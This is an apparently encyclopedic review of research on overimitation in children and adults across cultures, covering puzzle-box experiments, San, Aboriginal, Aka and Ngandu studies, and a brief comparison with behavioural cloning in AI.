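# Overimitation and norm learning across cultures

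## What overimitation is and how it is measured

Overimitation is the copying of actions that visibly contribute nothing to the goal. For example, an adult taps the lid of a see-through box with a stick, then opens a door in the front and takes out a sticker. A four-year-old who has watched will often tap the lid too, although the tapping visibly moves nothing. Developmental psychologists have studied the behaviour since the mid-2000s, mostly in children and mostly with boxes of this kind. They have found it in many cultures but disagree about its causes. It interests them because much of what a society hands down, from table manners to religious ritual, has no purpose that a newcomer could work out by looking, and a learner who copied only the useful steps would not pick it up.

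Horner and Whiten (2005) reported the first systematic test in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*. They built two plastic boxes, identical except that one was transparent and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, behind a sliding bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. A reward lay at the bottom of a tube that ran inward from the front hole. A rod pushed into the top hole struck a barrier and could not reach the reward.

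The demonstrator first hit the bolt with a metal rod, pushed or dragged the bolt out of the way, and inserted the rod in the top hole. None of these steps helped to get the reward. The demonstrator then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and drew out the reward. A watcher could see the rod stop at the barrier when the box was transparent, but could not tell which steps mattered when it was opaque.

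Horner and Whiten tested twelve wild-born chimpanzees aged 2 to 6 at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen children aged 3 and 4 from two Scottish nurseries. Each participant watched three demonstrations before a first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, then repeated the routine with the other box. Half of each species started with the opaque box. The researchers counted how often the rod went into each hole and calculated the share of insertions that went into the useless one.

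| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

*Median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole, from Horner and Whiten.*

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box used the top hole freely, then mostly stopped once they switched to the transparent box and could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box mostly ignored the top hole, even after they switched to the opaque one. The children kept using it whichever box they had. Each row had only six chimpanzees or eight children, but the difference between the species was clear.

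Ignorance of how rakes work probably doesn't explain the children's behaviour. In follow-up tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, and earlier research suggests that children of this age understand such tools at least as well.

It is less certain what the chimpanzees learned from the opaque box. Tennie (2010) objected that chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so they may have learned where to act without copying the action itself. Horner and Whiten found some evidence of closer copying, since chimpanzees that saw the door lifted tended to lift it and those that saw it slid tended to slide it. They found no such match for the bolt. Tennie's objection does not affect the result for children.

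### Imitation, emulation and overimitation

The experiment separates three ways of learning from a demonstrator. Imitation is copying what the demonstrator did, including the method. Emulation is reaching the same result without copying the method, as the chimpanzees did when they went straight to the front of the transparent box. Overimitation is imitation that includes actions that contribute nothing to the outcome, when the learner is able to see that they contribute nothing.

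Because of that last condition, a child who copies everything on the opaque box is not overimitating under the definition that Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues adopt in *'Over-imitation'*, their review of 54 studies. Copying everything is sensible when the mechanism is hidden. The definition also excludes a baby who turns on a lamp with its forehead after watching an adult do so, because the forehead, though an odd choice, does turn on the lamp. In the term "overimitation", which Lyons, Young and Keil introduced in 2007, "over" means only that children copy more than the goal requires, not that they add actions of their own, as some readers have thought.

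### The standard procedure

Most later studies keep the outline of the 2005 experiment. A demonstrator, live or on video, performs both relevant and irrelevant actions on a puzzle box or another object one to three times. The demonstrator or another adult then hands the child the object with a phrase such as "Now it's your turn", and either stays, turns away or leaves the room. The researchers record which irrelevant actions the child performs. In the better-controlled studies, another group of children gets the same object without having seen anyone use it.

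Small differences in procedure affect how much children copy. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan in which children copied most after the adult simply said "Now it's your turn", slightly less when the adult added that they could get the toy out however they wanted, and least when the adult said that some of the actions had been silly and asked them to leave those out. In another experiment they review, children copied about half as much when they watched a video instead of a live person. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, argue that such procedural details may partly produce effects that researchers have attributed to other causes.

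Scoring varies too. Many researchers give one point for each irrelevant action a child performs at least once. Others count repetitions, or use a proportion as Horner and Whiten did.

In an invented example, a four-year-old named Mira watches a demonstrator slide out the bolt, tap the lid, poke the rod into the top hole three times, then open the door and use the rod once in the front hole. Mira slides out the bolt, forgets to tap the lid, pokes the rod into the top hole five times, then opens the door and gets her sticker with a single push of the rod. With one point per irrelevant action, she scores 2 out of 3. On Horner and Whiten's measure, she scores 83 percent because 5 of her 6 insertions were in the top hole, which is higher than the demonstrator's 75 percent.

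Neither figure shows that Mira copied anything. Children tend to slide bolts and poke things into holes, so she might have done both without a demonstration. If twenty children who watched a demonstration average 1.8 points and twenty who saw nothing average 1.5, watching accounts for 0.3 of a point, and most of the apparent overimitation is ordinary play. If the second group averages 0.2 instead, watching accounts for 1.6 points, and little of it is ordinary play. This comparison works only for groups, so it can't show how much of Mira's own score came from watching.

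In a 2018 experiment by Schleihauf and colleagues, which Hoehl and colleagues discuss, children in one condition performed significantly more irrelevant actions than children in another. But even the higher rate did not differ significantly from that of a control group that had seen no demonstration, so the researchers concluded that neither condition had reliably produced overimitation. Without the control group, they could easily have concluded that one of them had.

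Horner and Whiten had no such control group. However, the bolt in their study could be removed by pushing or dragging, and children almost always used the method they had seen, which undirected play would not produce. Later studies did include control groups. Speidel and colleagues (2021) found that children aged two and a half to five who had watched a demonstration performed significantly more of the demonstrated actions than children in control groups. Pauen and Bach (2025), in *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children*, asked children to fetch a cookie from a transparent container, colour a picture and build a tower from packets of tissues. On all three tasks, children who had watched an adult do something pointless or odd did it more often than those who had not.

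### How overimitation changes with age

One might expect children to grow out of the habit as they come to understand how things work. On puzzle boxes the opposite happens.

The youngest children given a task of this type were 16 to 21 months old. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025) tested them at Concordia University in Montreal for *I wanna be like you*. The infants watched an experimenter open three boxes, each with two necessary actions and one irrelevant one, such as tapping the top or lifting a container twice. They scored one point for each irrelevant action they copied, up to three. On average they earned 16 percent of the available points, and about 41 percent of them copied at least one irrelevant action. The same infants reproduced 89 percent of the necessary actions, so inattention does not explain the low rate.

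The rate was low partly because the scoring was strict. When the researchers also counted near misses and actions performed after the toy was out, the average rose to 35 percent. Some of the tapping may also have been spontaneous, since every infant saw the demonstrations and there was no comparison group without them.

McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and overemulation*, found that children of 23 and 30 months still mostly performed only the necessary actions, whether the box was transparent or opaque. Overimitation then rises steeply. Hoehl and colleagues put the increase between late infancy and the preschool years at about 45 percent on the type of box that Horner and Whiten designed, with smaller increases from age 3 to 6. By 6, children copy almost as much as adults, who copy nearly everything. When McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten (2011), in *From over-imitation to super-copying*,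 gave the transparent box to children and adults, the adults got the reward out less efficiently.

Overimitation does not always increase with age. Hoehl and colleagues cite work by Freier, Cooper and Mareschal in which copying fell between the ages of 3 and 5 when the irrelevant actions were part of a familiar task, such as making a sandwich. Pauen and Bach also found that the age trend differed considerably across their tasks. The increase is best established for unfamiliar objects, where learners have little experience of their own to weigh against the demonstration.

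### Copying outside the laboratory

Overimitation could be an effect of being in an experiment. In a pilot for Horner and Whiten's 2005 study, children told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying her, and they were keen to show how well they could do it. Horner and Whiten then had her leave the room during each attempt, but a child left alone with a strange box may still guess what the adults are hoping for.

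*Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) tested visitors to Edinburgh Zoo without first telling them they were in an experiment. The researchers placed a transparent puzzle box among the games in a visitor area. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid the bolt out, struck the rod inside the useless top hole, then opened the front and took out a note. She laughed at the note, put everything back and walked away. She did this once, without teaching anyone. Other visitors found the box without seeing anyone use it. The researchers revealed themselves only after a visitor had got the note out, and all 221 participants said they had not known they were in a study.

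Of the 100 visitors who had seen the stranger, 84 (84%) performed some or all of the irrelevant actions, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not (15%), so most of the irrelevant behaviour came from watching. Of those 84, 78 removed the bolt by the technique they had seen. Children aged 4 to 9, children aged 10 to 15 and adults did not differ significantly, which is consistent with overimitation levelling off at around age six.

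The design has two weaknesses. Visitors who reached the box before the researcher could start the demonstration went into the control group, so assignment was not fully random. The people who staged the demonstration also recorded the results. A gap of almost 70 percentage points is probably too wide for either flaw to explain.

A laboratory result is harder to reconcile with it. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, Flynn and Smith (2012) found that adults overimitated even under time pressure with money at stake, but fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was a fellow participant. The stranger at the zoo had no more obvious authority than a fellow participant. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that people assume a fellow participant is as new to the task as they are, while a visitor who goes straight to a box and opens it seems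 to know how it works.

### Norms, conventions and sanctions

The zoo result shows that people copy useless steps when nobody has asked them to, but it doesn't show how they interpret those steps. They may see them as a norm, a standard of behaviour that a group expects its members to follow and enforces by correction or punishment. Waiting one's turn at a bakery is a norm, whereas sitting in the same seat on the morning train is only a habit, even if the whole carriage does it, because nobody objects when a passenger moves.

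A convention is a norm whose content is arbitrary, so another rule would have worked as well. The British drive on the left and the French on the right, and each rule works because everyone in the country follows it. A sanction is any response that penalises someone for breaking a norm, such as fining them, muttering "there is a queue", or no longer inviting them to dinner.

Children may tap a box before opening it because they think tapping is a convention. Horner and Whiten suggested in 2005 that children might be more susceptible than chimpanzees to cultural conventions. The puzzle box alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a child who thinks the tapping helps release the sticker will get the same score as one who thinks tapping is the proper way to open such boxes.

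### Imitation learning in AI

In artificial intelligence, by contrast, imitation learning means training a system on records of behaviour so that it reproduces that behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise Σ log π(a | s; θ), where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the action the demonstrator took. Language models are pretrained this way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word or word fragment as the action. This objective doesn't specify a goal for the task or distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Psychologists speak of overimitation only when there is a goal, some steps do not help to reach it, and the learner could have seen which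 ones. A child who taps on the lid has passed up a quicker way to the sticker, but a model cloned from records that include the tapping is doing what it was trained to do.

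## Evidence that overimitation is universal

For five years after Horner and Whiten's experiment, researchers studied overimitation only in affluent Western populations, so nobody could tell whether copying useless actions is a general way humans learn or a product of how Western parents teach. Mark Nielsen, a developmental psychologist at the University of Queensland, and Keyan Tomaselli, a South African researcher who made regular field trips to the Kalahari, set out to test this. They expected teaching to be the cause.

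Western parents often show a child how an object works, point out the parts that matter and go through the steps in order. A child raised this way can reasonably treat an adult's demonstration as a lesson and assume that the adult has checked that each step is worth doing. In many indigenous communities, adults give little instruction of this kind. Among the San, peoples of southern Africa descended from hunter-gatherers, a boy learns to use a bow and arrow by watching his father hunt and by trial and error, without direct teaching from his father. (Several papers call the San "Bushmen", the name that the communities in these studies prefer.) If instruction makes children overimitate, San children should overimitate less than children in a Western city.

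### San and Brisbane children

The prediction failed. In *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition*, Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) first tested 32 children aged 2 to 6. Half attended a child-care centre in Brisbane, and half lived in two remote San settlements, Witdraai in South Africa and Ngwatle in Botswana. The San children belonged to the first generation there that had not grown up fully within a hunting way of life.

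The experimenter used three opaque boxes, each with a toy inside and a stick or mallet beside it. Each demonstration combined an irrelevant action with an awkward but effective one. On one box, for example, the experimenter moved a stick in circles on the lid three times, which did nothing, then pressed the stick down on a knob to force open a door at the front. Pulling the knob by hand would have been easier. After three demonstrations, the experimenter handed over the closed box, said "Your turn", and gave the child a minute to respond. Other children received the same boxes and tools without a demonstration.

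The children in Brisbane sat at a table in an office. Those in the Kalahari sat on the ground outdoors, beside a dwelling or under a tree, with a plastic container as a table and a familiar community member nearby.

San children who had watched the demonstrations performed the irrelevant action on an average of 2.88 of the three boxes, and Brisbane children on 2.50. Children who saw no demonstration averaged only 0.13, so the tapping and wiping was not just play. The difference between the two communities was not statistically significant, but with eight children from each in the comparison, only a large difference would have been. The San average was higher, contrary to the prediction. San children were also about as likely as Brisbane children to use the tool to open the box.

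The boxes in this experiment were opaque, however, so children could not see that circling the lid did nothing. Their copying therefore falls outside the definition of overimitation that Hoehl and colleagues use. Nielsen and Tomaselli's second experiment largely dealt with this problem, although they designed it to answer a different question.

### Copying after finding an easier way

One study examined whether children overimitate because they are too young to work out which actions have an effect. If so, older children should overimitate less, and so should children who have already learned to open the experiment's box on their own. The researchers tested 62 San children aged 2 to 13 in Platfontein, a settlement outside Kimberley, South Africa. The children were !Xun and Khwe, whose families had come from Angola and Namibia after the South African Border War.

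Of these children, 34 watched the demonstrations and then tried the boxes, as in the first experiment. The other 28 first tried the boxes and tools on their own, then watched the demonstrations, then tried again. Three community members and three visitors gave the demonstrations, in case children copied an outsider differently from someone they knew.

| Children | Irrelevant action performed | Box opened with the tool |
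|---|---|---|
| After a demonstration only | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| Exploring, before any demonstration | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Same children, after a demonstration | 2.75 | 2.75 |

*Average number of boxes, out of three, in the Platfontein experiment by Nielsen and Tomaselli.*

Exploring the boxes beforehand made almost no difference to how much children copied. Ten of the 28 had worked out how to open all three boxes by hand, which gave them direct evidence that circling and tapping were unnecessary. After the demonstrations, all ten still performed the irrelevant action on all three boxes and opened all three with the tool. This is the strongest result in the paper, because these children had little reason to think the extra steps worked a hidden mechanism.

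Other experiments suggest that prior experience sometimes matters. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn in which five-year-olds who had explored a container themselves were later less likely to adopt irrelevant actions than children who had first watched a puppet open it. In Schleihauf and colleagues' 2018 experiment, children who had first seen an adult use the efficient method performed irrelevant actions no more often than children who had seen no demonstration, even after another adult demonstrated those actions. These children were alone when they took their turn, while the children at Platfontein sat across a desk from the demonstrator. However, Nielsen, Moore and Mohamedally gave four-year-olds three boxes of the types used at Platfontein, and prior exploration again had no effect on copying. An adult stayed in the room in that study too. The San result therefore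 shows that children can keep copying after they have found a better method, but it may not show that they would do so with nobody watching.

Who demonstrated the action made no difference. The San children copied the irrelevant action on an average of 2.81 boxes after watching a visitor and 2.78 after watching a member of their own community. If they had copied only to please a foreign guest, they should have copied members of their own community less.

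Nielsen and Tomaselli's figures show that copying increased with age, although their abstract states that age had no effect either. Children aged 2 to 5 copied the irrelevant action on an average of 2.65 of the three boxes, while every child aged 6 to 13 copied it on all three, a statistically significant difference. The older children also opened more boxes with the tool. These results support the universalist case. The San children showed the same rise with age that researchers had found on puzzle boxes in Western countries, whereas the theory that children copy because they are immature predicts a decline.

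From the two experiments, Nielsen and Tomaselli concluded that overimitation "may be a universal human trait", while noting that many populations remained to be tested. The scores more firmly support the narrower conclusion that San children overimitate at a high rate. It is harder to tell whether they overimitate exactly as much as Brisbane children, because most children in both places scored at or near the maximum of three, which left little room for a difference to appear.

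### Aboriginal Australian children and unfamiliar boxes

A child who has watched someone open one basket needs to know what to do with a basket of another shape. In *Where Culture Takes Hold*, Nielsen, Mushin, Tomaselli and Whiten (2014) tested whether children carry irrelevant actions over to new objects. The study added Aboriginal Australian children to the comparison.

The first experiment involved 64 San children from Platfontein and 64 Brisbane children, all aged 3 to 6. According to Hoehl and colleagues' summary, the researchers used a cube-shaped box and two flatter ones, one of them transparent. The demonstrator removed a dowel from the top, pushed at dowels with a stick and tapped the stick three times inside a hole, none of which helped to open the box. The demonstrator then slid or lifted open the front and used the stick to take out a toy.

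Some children then tried the box they had seen, and others received a different box. Another group had the chance to explore instead of watching a demonstration, and then also received a different box. If these children learned to use the stick and the dowels in the same way through free play, there would be no reason to credit the demonstration.

Children performed more irrelevant actions with the box the demonstrator had used than in any other condition. They also performed more useful actions with it than children in either group that received a different box. San and Brisbane children did not differ in this condition or after free exploration. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that children in every community overimitated at a high rate and applied what they had learned about one object to another.

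Brisbane children did perform more of the irrelevant actions than San children when they had to apply a demonstration to a different box. The abstract does not mention this difference, which is the clearest sign of cultural variation in the universalists' data. But Brisbane children also performed more of the useful steps on the new box, so the difference does not necessarily mean that San children are less willing to copy useless ones. Brisbane children may have been quicker to treat the new box as another version of the first, perhaps because they had handled more manufactured toys and containers, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

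In the second experiment, the researchers compared 19 Aboriginal Australian children from Yanyuwa and Garrwa communities in the Northern Territory with 19 children from Brisbane. The procedure was similar, but after each child's first attempt the researchers reloaded the box and offered a second. One group watched a demonstration on the flat box, practised on it, and then moved on to the cube. This condition replaced free exploration without a demonstration.

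Practice gave these children a chance to discover that they could skip the irrelevant steps, but they performed both the irrelevant and the useful actions at similar rates regardless of their earlier experience with the boxes. This agrees with the result from Platfontein, where opening the boxes by hand had not discouraged children from using the longer method. It also extends the finding to a population with no recent historical connection to the San.

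When Hoehl and colleagues reviewed the field, every cross-cultural study had reported at least some overimitation, including studies of children in Japan and the South Pacific nation of Vanuatu. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) found that among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of the Central African Republic, children copied very little but adults overimitated.

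The strength of this evidence depends on what "universal" means. There is good evidence, including from Aka adults, that people in every society become capable of overimitation and do it in some circumstances. Findings from San and Aboriginal children also support the stronger claim that children everywhere overimitate at the same age and to the same extent, but findings from Aka children contradict it. Nielsen and his co-authors have not always distinguished between these meanings. Berl and Hewlett counted three of the Nielsen group's publications that describe overimitation as a universal human trait. They also cited Whiten, a co-author of the 2014 study, as considering that claim premature.

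The evidence from hunter-gatherer peoples also depends heavily on one research group. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of research on foraging societies, lists four studies, all by Nielsen and his colleagues, that found San or Aboriginal children overimitating as often as children in Brisbane.

### Overimitation as an adaptation for culture

If children in very different societies overimitate, natural selection may have favoured the behaviour, even though a child who taps a box for no reason wastes time and effort. The usual explanation is that puzzle boxes are not representative of the problems human learners have faced. Many useful techniques are causally opaque, meaning that a learner cannot tell from watching why each step is there. A learner who drops the steps that seem pointless will sometimes drop a necessary one.

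Let *c* be the effort of copying a step, *L* the loss from leaving out a necessary step, and *p* the probability that a step that looks pointless is necessary. Copying such a step is better on average than leaving it out when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c/L*.

In an invented example, a girl watches her aunt prepare a poisonous root for eating. The aunt wraps the pulp in leaves overnight, and the girl cannot see why. Wrapping takes five minutes, but if it is necessary and she skips it, she has to throw away ten hours of work. Five minutes is 1/120 of ten hours, so she should copy the step if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 120 chance that it matters, even if she is almost sure that it doesn't. If skipping it could also poison her family, an even smaller chance would be enough.

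By the same formula, a learner does better to leave out the useless step on a transparent puzzle box, because they can see that *p* is close to zero. The adaptation argument therefore has to explain why children still copy it. According to Hoehl and colleagues, Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini suggested in 2005 that children do not weigh up each step but follow a rule of thumb, which is roughly to copy whatever a person does deliberately. On this account, the rule works well in daily life, where most deliberate actions have a purpose, and overimitation is an occasional mistake that it produces when an experimenter stages an action without one.

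Nielsen and Tomaselli give the copied actions themselves a more important role. Human groups often pursue the same ends by different means, and those means are much of what distinguishes one culture from another. Many peoples cook meat, for instance, but they prepare and cook it differently. A child who wants to take part in a group's life has to learn its way of doing things as well as how to get the result, so copying a roundabout method is not a mistake.

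If children copy as insurance against leaving out something important, those who already know an easier way should copy less, at least when they are sure of it. If they copy to learn how people here do things, knowing an easier way shouldn't matter. The ten San children who abandoned their own method fit Nielsen and Tomaselli's version better, although a rule of thumb strong enough to override a few minutes' experience would produce the same behaviour.

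Comparisons with other apes provide further support. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes several other supposed differences between humans and apes, found no evidence so far that apes copy actions visibly irrelevant to the goal. This agrees with Horner and Whiten's result for chimpanzees. A behaviour found in many human societies but not in our closest relatives could well have evolved in the human line.

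Children could also learn to overimitate from experience. In every society they grow up among adults whose deliberate actions usually have a point, so they could learn that copying such actions is useful. This would produce overimitation in the Kalahari, Brisbane and the Northern Territory, and it would fit the increase with age, since older children have had more time to learn. The findings therefore do not show that selection favoured overimitation as such. To separate an evolved disposition from a habit that children learn everywhere, researchers would need to test children whose experience taught them something different, and none of these experiments included such a group.

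Nielsen and Tomaselli also considered a more specific evolved mechanism, proposed by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. They argue that adults signal when they are showing a child something worth learning, for example by making eye contact, and that children have evolved to treat what follows as a lesson. This should work even where adults rarely teach in the Western manner. The San results are consistent with that idea, since the experimenter deliberately demonstrated each box to the child. But the zoo visitors in Edinburgh copied a stranger who was not teaching anyone, so overimitation cannot require such a signal.

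Children are also selective in what they copy, so "copy everything" is too strong a description. Hoehl and colleagues cite experiments in which children left out irrelevant actions that the demonstrator seemed to perform by accident, and Nielsen and Tomaselli themselves acknowledge such selectivity. Any evolved rule must therefore be sensitive to the demonstrator's intentions. This restriction doesn't weaken the adaptation argument, because accidents are unlikely to be part of a useful technique.

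### The cost of copying

The argument from natural selection also depends on how much a child loses by copying. Tapping a lid takes only a second or two, and copying usually works. A child who gave up food or toys to copy would be harder to explain. In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, children kept performing irrelevant actions during a race against an orangutan puppet, even though this made them lose. However, they may have thought the rules required these actions and that leaving them out would be cheating.

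Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli (2022), in *The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour*, tried to make copying more clearly disadvantageous. They recruited 108 Australian and San children aged 3 to 6 and analysed the results of 87. They excluded the other 21, mostly because the children were too shy to take part.

The apparatus was two lidded boxes side by side, with a sliding dowel between them. Pushing the dowel fully to one side locked the box on that side and unlocked the other. In one condition, the experimenter tapped a wooden cube on a lid three times, used a stick to push the cube against the dowel, showed that one box was now locked, and opened the other. The experimenter did this twice, then reset the dowel. As the child watched, the experimenter put two toys into the box that the demonstration had locked and one toy into the box that it had opened. Copying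 the demonstration exactly would therefore get the child one toy instead of the two available by pushing the dowel the other way.

In another condition, the experimenter pushed the dowel directly with the stick, without using the cube. A final group saw no demonstration. Every child had two turns and could collect at most four toys, while exact copying would yield two. The researchers expected the children who saw no demonstration to collect the most toys and those who saw the tapping to collect the fewest.

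| Demonstration | Average number of taps | Average number of toys |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping, then pushing the dowel | 5.52 | 2.22 |
| Pushing the dowel only | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| None | 0.04 | 1.64 |

*Totals over two turns, from Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli. Exact copying of the tapping would produce six taps.*

Children in both communities overimitated. Among those who saw the tapping, San children averaged 5.14 taps and Australian children 5.82, not a significant difference. The researchers excluded one Australian child who did nothing but tap the cube, 57 times on the first turn and 62 on the second. The number of toys was slightly higher among children who had seen a demonstration, but not significantly so. Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli concluded that overimitation may be less of a disadvantage than researchers had assumed, at least in situations like this one.

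They also offered a less favourable reading. Children who had seen how the dowel worked had enough information to collect all four toys, yet averaged little more than two. The children may have concentrated so hard on the experimenter's actions that they failed to see how to use the same mechanism to open the fuller box.

The averages support this reading. Any child who opened a box on both turns got at least two toys, so the average of 1.64 among children without a demonstration means that some of them failed to open one. Watching the experimenter probably helped children open a box but steered them towards the side with fewer toys, and these effects could cancel out in the total. Similar totals therefore show only that children did about as well by copying as by working alone, and copying may still have lost them some toys.

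The design also provides little evidence about whether children copy an irrelevant action when doing so reduces their reward. Children lost toys by pushing the dowel in the direction they had seen, but pushing the dowel was a useful step. Tapping the cube, the irrelevant action, only took time, so children who saw the tapping collected as many toys as those who did not. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments in which the irrelevant action itself reduces the reward.

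Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported that preschool children who saw ritual-like actions copied them faithfully, even though they had to give up stickers to do so. Children who saw actions that were not ritual-like ignored them and collected the maximum number of stickers. *Do children imitate even when it is costly?* (2023) reports that context also affected copying in a task with marshmallows as the reward. When the demonstration presented building a tower as the goal, children copied the necessary actions and put finishing the tower ahead of collecting marshmallows. When it presented stacking the materials as a convention to follow before collecting marshmallows, they did the stacking but then found their own way to collect more.

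Some children will give up a reward to copy even when they can see what they are giving up, which the insurance argument alone does not predict. But they do not do this for every deliberate action. If children simply copied whatever an adult did on purpose, both of Zhao's groups would have lost their stickers.

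## Evidence that overimitation varies with culture

Nielsen and colleagues found that San and Aboriginal children copied as much as children in Brisbane. But all the San and Aboriginal children had access to schools, though some had much less than others, and their communities had lived for decades under political, economic and religious pressure from Western society. If schooling or manufactured goods encourage overimitation, they could have done so in the Kalahari as well as in Brisbane. The similar scores would then be evidence about modern childhoods, with little bearing on human nature.

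Berl and Hewlett raised this objection and looked for people to whom it would not apply. More broadly, they cited an estimate that psychologists had spent 95 percent of their research effort on 12 percent of the world's population, and complained that psychologists then described the results as facts about people in general.

Researchers can ask whether people in every society overimitate at some point in their lives. They can also compare how much people in different societies overimitate, at what age they start and how long the copied actions last. Societies can differ in only one of these respects. Almost all children learn to walk, for example, but some start months before others.

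### Two neighbouring peoples in the Congo Basin

The Aka hunt and gather in the rainforests of the Central African Republic and the northern Republic of the Congo. They move camp several times a year in groups of 25 to 35, and none of the Aka in Berl and Hewlett's study had ever attended school. The Ngandu farm manioc, corn and plantains in nearby villages, trade crops for the Aka's meat, and speak a closely related language. They have had a primary school for at least 40 years, and they expect children to respect elders and people of higher status. Although the two peoples are in regular contact, they raise their children differently. Berl and Hewlett predicted that children in both groups would overimitate, since children in every society previously tested had done so.

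They recruited 28 Aka children and 29 Ngandu children, aged 4 to 7, and 14 Aka adults, aged 20 to 38. Political unrest was one reason they could not test Ngandu adults. Nineteen Aka children, 20 Ngandu children and 10 Aka adults watched a demonstration. The others were given the box and asked only, "Can you find the treat?"

The box was a transparent cube about 15 cm across, similar to Horner and Whiten's, with a piece of bubble gum behind the front door. A local man in his late thirties tapped one side of the box with a metal tool, tapped the other side, slid open a door on top and tapped the barrier beneath it. None of these four actions helped him reach the gum, which he then took out by sliding the front door aside. He performed the whole sequence three times, said "Your turn", and sat beside the participant without intervening. The researchers had first trained an Ngandu man to demonstrate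 for the Aka, but many Aka children, particularly girls, declined to take part out of deference to him, so an Aka man took over.

Berl and Hewlett classed a successful attempt as imitation if it included any of the four useless actions, and as emulation if it included none. They compared their participants with British children whom McGuigan and colleagues had tested on similar boxes.

| Group | Average age | Emulated |
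|---|---|---|
| Aka children | 5.4 | 60% |
| Ngandu children | 5.4 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 28.1 | 11% |
| British toddlers (23 months) | 1.9 | 67% |
| British toddlers (30 months) | 2.5 | 50% |
| British three-year-olds | 3.6 | 0% |
| British five-year-olds | 5.4 | 0% |

*Share of participants who emulated, from Berl and Hewlett. The figures for the Aka and Ngandu cover only those who got the reward. The British figures classify each child by their main approach.*

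On this measure, Aka children looked more like British toddlers than like British children of their own age. Some Aka children did overimitate, however, since 40 percent of those who got the gum had copied at least one useless action.

These percentages represent small numbers of people. The 60 percent figure is 9 of 15 Aka children, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 32 to 84 percent, and the adult figure corresponds to about one person. Even so, the differences were statistically significant, both between Aka and Ngandu children and between Aka children and Aka adults.

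The percentages also leave out 4 Aka and 7 Ngandu children who watched a demonstration but never got the gum. Leaving them out does not explain most of the gap between the groups, because including them narrows it only a little. Of all the children who watched, 9 of 19 Aka (47%) and 2 of 20 Ngandu (10%) got the gum without copying any useless actions.

The two groups of children differ less clearly on other measures. Aka children performed significantly fewer useless actions than Aka adults, but not significantly fewer than Ngandu children. On Horner and Whiten's measure, the share of insertions that went into the useless hole, Aka children scored below both other groups. Berl and Hewlett also measured how closely participants followed the demonstrated order, by dividing the longest run of actions that matched the demonstration by six, the number of steps. Someone who tapped both sides, slid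 the top door and then skipped the barrier would score three sixths. Aka adults scored higher than either group of children, while Aka and Ngandu children did not differ significantly. The evidence that Aka children differ from Aka adults is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ from Ngandu children.

The comparison with people who saw no demonstration was weak because only 13 of those 22 people engaged with the box. Across all three groups, participants who had watched a demonstration performed more useless actions than those who had not, but the difference was only narrowly statistically significant. There were too few people to test for this difference within each group.

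### Why the adults matter

Aka children tended to emulate, but nearly all Aka adults copied the useless steps. This suggests that growing up Aka does not simply make people indifferent to them. Berl and Hewlett concluded that overimitation may emerge later in small-scale, non-Western societies than in Western ones. Their study is evidence against a universal starting age, but it supports the weaker claim that people in every society overimitate at some point.

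The adults overimitated even though they, like the children, had never attended school. People can therefore develop the behaviour without schooling, though school might still make it appear earlier.

It is unclear at what age the change happens, because Berl and Hewlett tested nobody between 7 and 20, and copying did not increase with age among the children they did test. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) cites the Aka result as showing that children without formal schooling overimitate only from the age of seven, but the data do not support so exact a figure. Berl and Hewlett also did not follow the same people over time, so part of the gap between children and adults could come from differences between generations. The obvious way to find out when the change happens would be to test Aka children aged 8 to 15 on the same box.

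Berl and Hewlett offer several explanations based on Aka childhood. The Aka value equality and personal autonomy, so a child has less reason to treat an older person's way of doing something as authoritative. Young Aka children may also mostly handle objects whose workings they can see, while tools and rituals with hidden workings become more common as they grow up. They think the most powerful explanation may be that Western parents and schools teach children early on to learn through instruction, whereas Aka children learn most of their skills by watching, imitating and joining in.

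The study cannot separate these explanations, because the Ngandu differ from the Aka in schooling, farming and respect for elders. A lack of instruction at home cannot be the full explanation, because San children also received little of it and still copied almost everything. Access to school might explain the difference between San and Aka children, since the San children had some and the Aka had none, but the unschooled Aka adults show that school cannot be the only factor.

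A late start would also weaken the argument that overimitation evolved to transmit culture. Aka children learn hunting, gathering and camp life, yet they mostly skipped the useless actions when getting gum from the box. Early, indiscriminate copying of such actions therefore doesn't seem necessary to pass on a culture. A defender could answer that a plastic box is not part of Aka culture and that the same children may copy a ritual much more closely, which Berl and Hewlett did not test.

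### How consistently children copy

An average score combines how many children overimitate with how consistently those children do it. Researchers who compared children in Namibia and Germany in 2020 examined the two separately. The Namibian children were Hai||om, a population that lived by hunting and gathering until recently, and the German children lived in a city. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had disagreed partly because some tasks demanded more attention and memory than others, so they kept those demands to a minimum.

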